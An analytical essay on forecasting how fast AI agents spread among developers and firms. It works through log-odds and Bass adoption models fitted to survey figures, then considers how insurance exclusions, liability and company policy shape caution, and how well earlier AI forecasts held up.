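A company gives better evidence of caution when it acts alone and to its own disadvantage. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators and already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead, though he is not a neutral judge. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after the break-ins they disclosed in July.

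So developers can slow down alone, at least briefly. But both pauses followed harm to outside companies that could blame or sue the developer responsible. Rivals don't share that blame or liability, so it doesn't cancel out as the harm from a global catastrophe does in Tan's model. The pauses may also have been necessary to fix the security failures, in which case we can learn little from them about whether either company would give up its place in the race to avoid a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

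## How should exposure enter a forecast of AI agent deployment?

How much exposure matters depends on what kind of deployment is being forecast. Most people's caution has almost no effect on when someone first runs a dangerous kind of agent, because that depends on the least cautious actor, but it matters a lot for when half of a population will use agents. Software developers have probably already reached that halfway point, since 59% of the people Stack Overflow surveyed in April 2026 used agents at work.

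People start using AI well before they stop checking it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked more than 14,000 people how far they trust AI's output. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions, while 48% trusted it when they could easily verify the result. The survey's headline figure of 87% with some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier, includes that 48% and another 16% who trust AI only with low-risk work.

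High-consequence use is also much rarer than use in general. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of people who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems (the live systems customers rely on). A forecaster who gives a single date for "deployment" could easily be right about one kind of use and years off about another.

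### Comparing speeds

Use of a new technology usually grows slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The logistic model explains this by assuming that people adopt because others have. If *F* is the share of people using the technology, it grows each year by

d*F*/d*t* = *r* × *F* × (1 − *F*)

Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few people are left to join. Under this model, the log-odds of use, ln(*F* / (1 − *F*)), rise by a constant *r* every year, so going from 10% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%. Log-odds are therefore fairer than percentage points for comparing technologies at different stages of adoption.

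The next step is to choose a reference class, meaning similar technologies whose spread is already on record. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the figures for developers' use of AI tools of any kind, which can be set beside those for cars, surgery, trading and hospitals:

| Technology | Change in use | Period | Yearly rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD users, as a share of cars delivered | 11% to 17% | December 2024 to September 2026 | 0.3 |
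| Robots in Michigan general surgery | 1.8% to 15.1% | 2012 to 2018 | 0.4 |
| High-frequency trading in US stocks | 20% to 60% | 2005 to 2009 | 0.4 |
| AI tools among developers | 44% to 79% | 2023 to 2025 | 0.8 |
| Generative AI in US hospitals' records systems | 31.5% to 61% | 2024 to 2025 | 1.2 |
| AI agents at work | 31% to 59% | 2025 to April 2026 | 1.3 |

Surgical robots and high-frequency trading spread at almost the same pace, even though the robots mostly endanger patients and the trading mostly endangered the money of the firms that chose it. If personal exposure strongly slowed adoption, we'd expect high-frequency trading to have spread much more slowly, unless competition offset the effect.

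The three technologies adopted fastest are all software that people could try cheaply. But the table exaggerates their lead, because their figures include anyone who uses the technology at all, while the figures for surgery and trading measure how much of the work the technology does.

A good reference class should match the forecast in who chooses the technology, who bears the harm, and how easily they can stop using it. Developers' earlier use of AI tools is a reasonable choice for a freelancer's coding agent. Insulin systems and surgical robots are a closer match for an agent that controls medical equipment, even though they are older and contain much less AI.

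### Where caution fits in the curve

The logistic model has no place for the people who go first, since it assumes that everyone copies someone. A model that Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published in 1969 adds them. Of the people who haven't yet adopted, the share who do so in a given year is

*p* + *q* × *F*

where *p* measures how readily people adopt without any example to follow, and *q* measures how strongly existing users draw others in.

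If *p* is 3% and *q* is 40%, half of the population will have adopted after about seven years. If people are so wary of going first that *p* falls by half, this takes about nine years. If *q* falls by half instead, it takes almost ten.

People who wait to see what happens to others lower *p*, but whether their caution also lowers *q* depends on what they see. If the harm takes years to appear, early users will look safe and happy, and the product will spread among cautious people much as a harmless one would.

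The Bass model is better suited to thinking about exposure, but it's harder to fit. A forecaster has to estimate *p*, *q* and the share of people who will ever adopt, which takes at least three measurements and preferably many more. Stack Overflow's figures for agents provide only two, so the forecaster has to use the logistic model and guess the ceiling.

### Which adjustments have numbers behind them

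An adjustment for exposure should cover only the difference in exposure between the reference class and the technology in the forecast. Tesla drivers were already risking their lives, so any slowing from fear is already included in their figure of 0.3 a year. Subtracting more for fear would count it twice.

Some of the best data are on the cost of a trial. FSD's log-odds rose by about 0.14 in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, when Tesla was replacing a purchase price of thousands of dollars with a monthly fee, they rose at a yearly rate of about 0.5. Tesla made other changes at the same time, so cheaper trials explain only part of the more than threefold increase in the rate.

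Patients in highly competitive hospital markets were two to five times as likely to get robotic surgery. This finding covers one technology in one industry, but it gives forecasters a starting range for the effect of competition. For AI developers racing for an enormous prize, there are only theoretical models, and their results depend on what each developer expects its rivals to do.

A forecaster can easily calculate the effect of delayed or hidden harm once they know the length of the delay, but they usually have to guess it. Until the harm becomes visible, people will adopt the product as if it were as safe as it looks. Any reduction in forecast adoption to account for caution should therefore be small at first and grow only after the harm becomes visible.

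Forecasters have to estimate the effect of reversibility mostly by judgement. In theory, someone who can stop at any time and undo the damage has no reason to wait, so agents that edit recoverable files should spread faster than agents that send payments, but no study shows how much faster.

The exposure share also has to be set mostly by judgement, even though the idea of cautious adoption depends on it. The New England bankers took fewer risks when they had more to lose, but the experiments on choosing for oneself and for others mostly found no extra caution about harm to oneself. Neither result provides a multiplier for the pace of adoption. A sensible approach is to make the forecast once with no reduction for exposure and once with the pace halved, then check whether the difference matters. Halving is a guess, and a fairly large reduction given that surgical robots spread no faster than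 trading software.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the event is that 90% of the kind of people who answer Stack Overflow's surveys use agents at work. The log-odds are:

- 31% (2025): ln(0.31 / 0.69) = −0.80
- 59% (April 2026): ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36
- 90%: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The log-odds of use rose by about 1.16 between the surveys, which were roughly eleven months apart, and must rise another 1.83 for use to reach 90%. At the same pace, that takes about 1.6 more intervals of the same length, until autumn 2027. If caution halves the pace, it takes about 3.1 intervals, until early 2029. If agents slow to 0.84 a year, the rate at which AI tools spread between 2024 and 2025, use reaches 90% in the middle of 2028.

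The value of a delay of almost a year and a half depends on how fast people find faults. Suppose the agents in use in April 2026 had a fault that took eleven months to surface. By then, 82% of people would be using agents if adoption had continued at its original pace, and 72% if caution had halved that pace. The caution would have kept only one person in ten from being exposed to the fault.

These dates are illustrative, mainly because the two samples differ. More than 49,000 people answered the 2025 survey (Stack Overflow, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025), but only 1,100 answered the one in April 2026. Chance variation in the smaller sample could by itself move the estimate of 1.6 intervals to anywhere from 1.3 to 1.9. The respondents also chose to take part, which is a bigger problem.

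Later surveys won't easily settle the matter either. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey stopped asking about AI tools in the "development process" and asked instead about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work. It also no longer asked whether respondents were developers by profession, so analysts have to identify professionals another way.

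By another measure, the event has already happened. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's April survey put those figures at 50% and 37%. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers and weighted the results to represent developers worldwide, whereas Stack Overflow's smaller survey included other professionals. JetBrains sells coding tools, including agents, though it adjusted the results for how familiar people were with its products.

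The gap between 50% and 90% is 2.2 in log-odds, nearly twice the growth that Stack Overflow measured between its two surveys. The choice of survey therefore affects the forecast more than whether caution halves the pace of adoption.

The calculation also assumes that everyone will eventually use agents, but 21% of the people in the April survey used no AI tools. If they never start, use will level off at 79% and never reach 90%, no matter how willing everyone else is to take risks.

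Individual products can spread much faster than agents as a whole because users switch between them. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May–July, while the share using the rival product Cursor fell from 18% to 12%. A forecast about a fault in one company's model should use the adoption curve of the product that runs on it.

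### What "without regulation" leaves in place

A forecast of what would happen without regulation is a conditional forecast. If governments do regulate, it will be very hard to check, because nobody will observe the unregulated world. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

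Removing regulation would probably have little effect on the adoption of coding agents, since most programmers can already use them without a licence or an inspection. It might have more effect in banking, where daily use of agents was 1.0 lower in log-odds than in financial technology in Stack Overflow's April survey. If rules explained the whole gap, which is unlikely, removing them would bring the banks' adoption forward by nine or ten months at the recent pace.

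Even without binding rules on AI, courts would still make people pay for harm. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits increased almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and more than doubled in 2025. Most involved issues such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders. Few firms are likely to supervise an agent's commands more closely because someone sued over training data. Accidents caused by agents may lead to lawsuits that are more relevant, but liability has so far been a weak and poorly targeted restraint on agents.

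Insurance affects exposure more directly. Ordinary liability policies may cover harm from AI because nothing in them excludes it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The definition of generative AI in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes systems that create code, so it seems to include coding agents. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering directors' liability and professional errors.

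Suppose a firm's agent saves it $30,000 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $5 million claim. If the firm's insurance covers the claim and the premium doesn't depend on the agent, the firm should use the agent. If the policy excludes the claim, the firm faces expected claims costs of $50,000 a year and should either stop using the agent or supervise it much more closely.

An insurance exclusion for AI can make a firm more careful only if the firm knows about it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading and that most insurance brokers' clients haven't checked their policies. These firms have become more exposed without becoming more cautious. They will learn of the exclusion when an insurer refuses a claim, and if the claim is larger than their assets, the victims will bear part of the loss.

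Insurers disagree about how far to limit coverage of AI. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers who state a position on AI exclude it more often than they cover it. Cyber insurers, who cover hacking and computer failures, are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some are discussing exclusions for the kind of accident that worries forecasters most, in which a single model causes losses at many companies at once.

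Cyber policies may also leave a gap for AI agents. They usually require a security event such as unauthorised access, but an agent can do damage with access that the company deliberately gave it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says property or cyber insurance might still cover some losses, such as those from a failed logistics platform that disrupts a supply chain. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some insurers sell separate AI cover, but there have been too few claims to price it well, so premiums are probably a poor guide to which users are careful.

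It's too early to quantify the effect of insurance in the forecast. In July 2026, neither the lawyer nor the Verisk executive interviewed by Insurance Journal knew how many insurers were using the exclusions. The lawyer expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but noted that harsh terms could drive customers to other insurers.

Company policy can restrict the use of AI agents or encourage it. Charles Schwab stops its agents from moving clients' money, but many managers are pressing their staff to use agents. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. The share of respondents who saw cost as a barrier had fallen from 53% to 38% in a year. A forecaster shouldn't assume that companies left to themselves would mostly restrain their employees.

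Customers' demands don't reliably slow adoption either, because customers often want both the new product and protection from its risks. Some surely refuse to let a supplier's agent access their data. But patients helped to spread surgical robots by asking for them, and Beazley, a British insurer, told Claims Journal that companies want their general cyber policies to cover AI.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

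Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

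The largest forecasting errors were about what AI can do. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

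Forecasts of adoption were also too low, but by much less. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast for the leading developers' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any.

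So it would be a mistake to assume that the huge error about mathematics also applies to deployment. Todd also chose which forecasts to score and was partly judging his own work.

Bold forecasts of adoption can also be wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions and had settled five by August 2026. Four of those had missed, including the predictions that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are more likely than most to be too bold. The code prediction may have just been too early, since Claude Code was writing about 90% of its own code by 2026.

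In another of the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and said hospitals should therefore stop training them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides that accompany the essay, Narayanan points out that forecasts instead show radiology growing for decades. He doesn't think this is because radiologists are still better than AI at some identifiable task. A job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case AI could become very capable without replacing the people who do it.

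Narayanan also notes that when 40% of American adults were using generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That estimate is from August 2024, which is old for this field, but Todd's 5.7% of work tasks and Stack Overflow's 20% for production systems are more recent and support the same view. AI use has spread widely, but most work is still done without it, and developers mostly keep it away from systems where a mistake would be serious.

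This supports slow diffusion, but not necessarily over decades. If the share of tasks that AI assists with grew by 0.4 a year in log-odds, as adoption of surgical robots and high-frequency trading did, it would rise from 5.7% to half in about seven years. At 0.8 a year, the rate for developers' AI tools, it would take about three and a half years. Assisting with a task is very different from doing it unchecked, so a forecast should put unchecked delegation later than either of these estimates.

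### What would change the forecast

Some observations would be worth more than another survey of how many people use agents:

- **High-consequence use.** If the share of developers using AI on production systems rises from 20% to 40% in the next annual survey, dangerous uses are spreading nearly as fast as agents in general did. Forecasts of high-consequence deployment should then move earlier.
- **A retreat after an accident.** Investors dropped portfolio insurance after the 1987 crash. If many users gave up agents after a serious accident, with no new rule or price increase to explain it, exposure would deserve a much larger adjustment. It would deserve less if use kept growing after an accident that badly hurt users themselves.
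- **Self-employed developers.** They bear more of the harm from their own agents than employees do, and they made up 10.5% of respondents in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, up from 3.9%. Stack Overflow has published each respondent's answers, so researchers can already compare the two groups. If the self-employed trust AI with important decisions much less often than employees doing similar work, that would be some of the best evidence yet that exposure makes agent users careful.
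- **Insurance renewals.** Firms that lose their cover might restrict their agents, buy special cover that requires human approval, or carry on as before. The first two would show that insurance can slow delegation without a regulator.
- **A court ruling on an agent that worked as designed.** If the company using the agent has to pay for a costly decision that involved no hacker and no software fault, other companies will have a stronger reason to check what their agents do. If the loss stays with the victim, they'll have less.
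- **The time it takes to find faults.** Researchers found OpenClaw's faults quickly, but those were mostly flaws they could find by looking. If the next serious fault goes unnoticed for a year, even users who are afraid of it will have adopted the agent by then.
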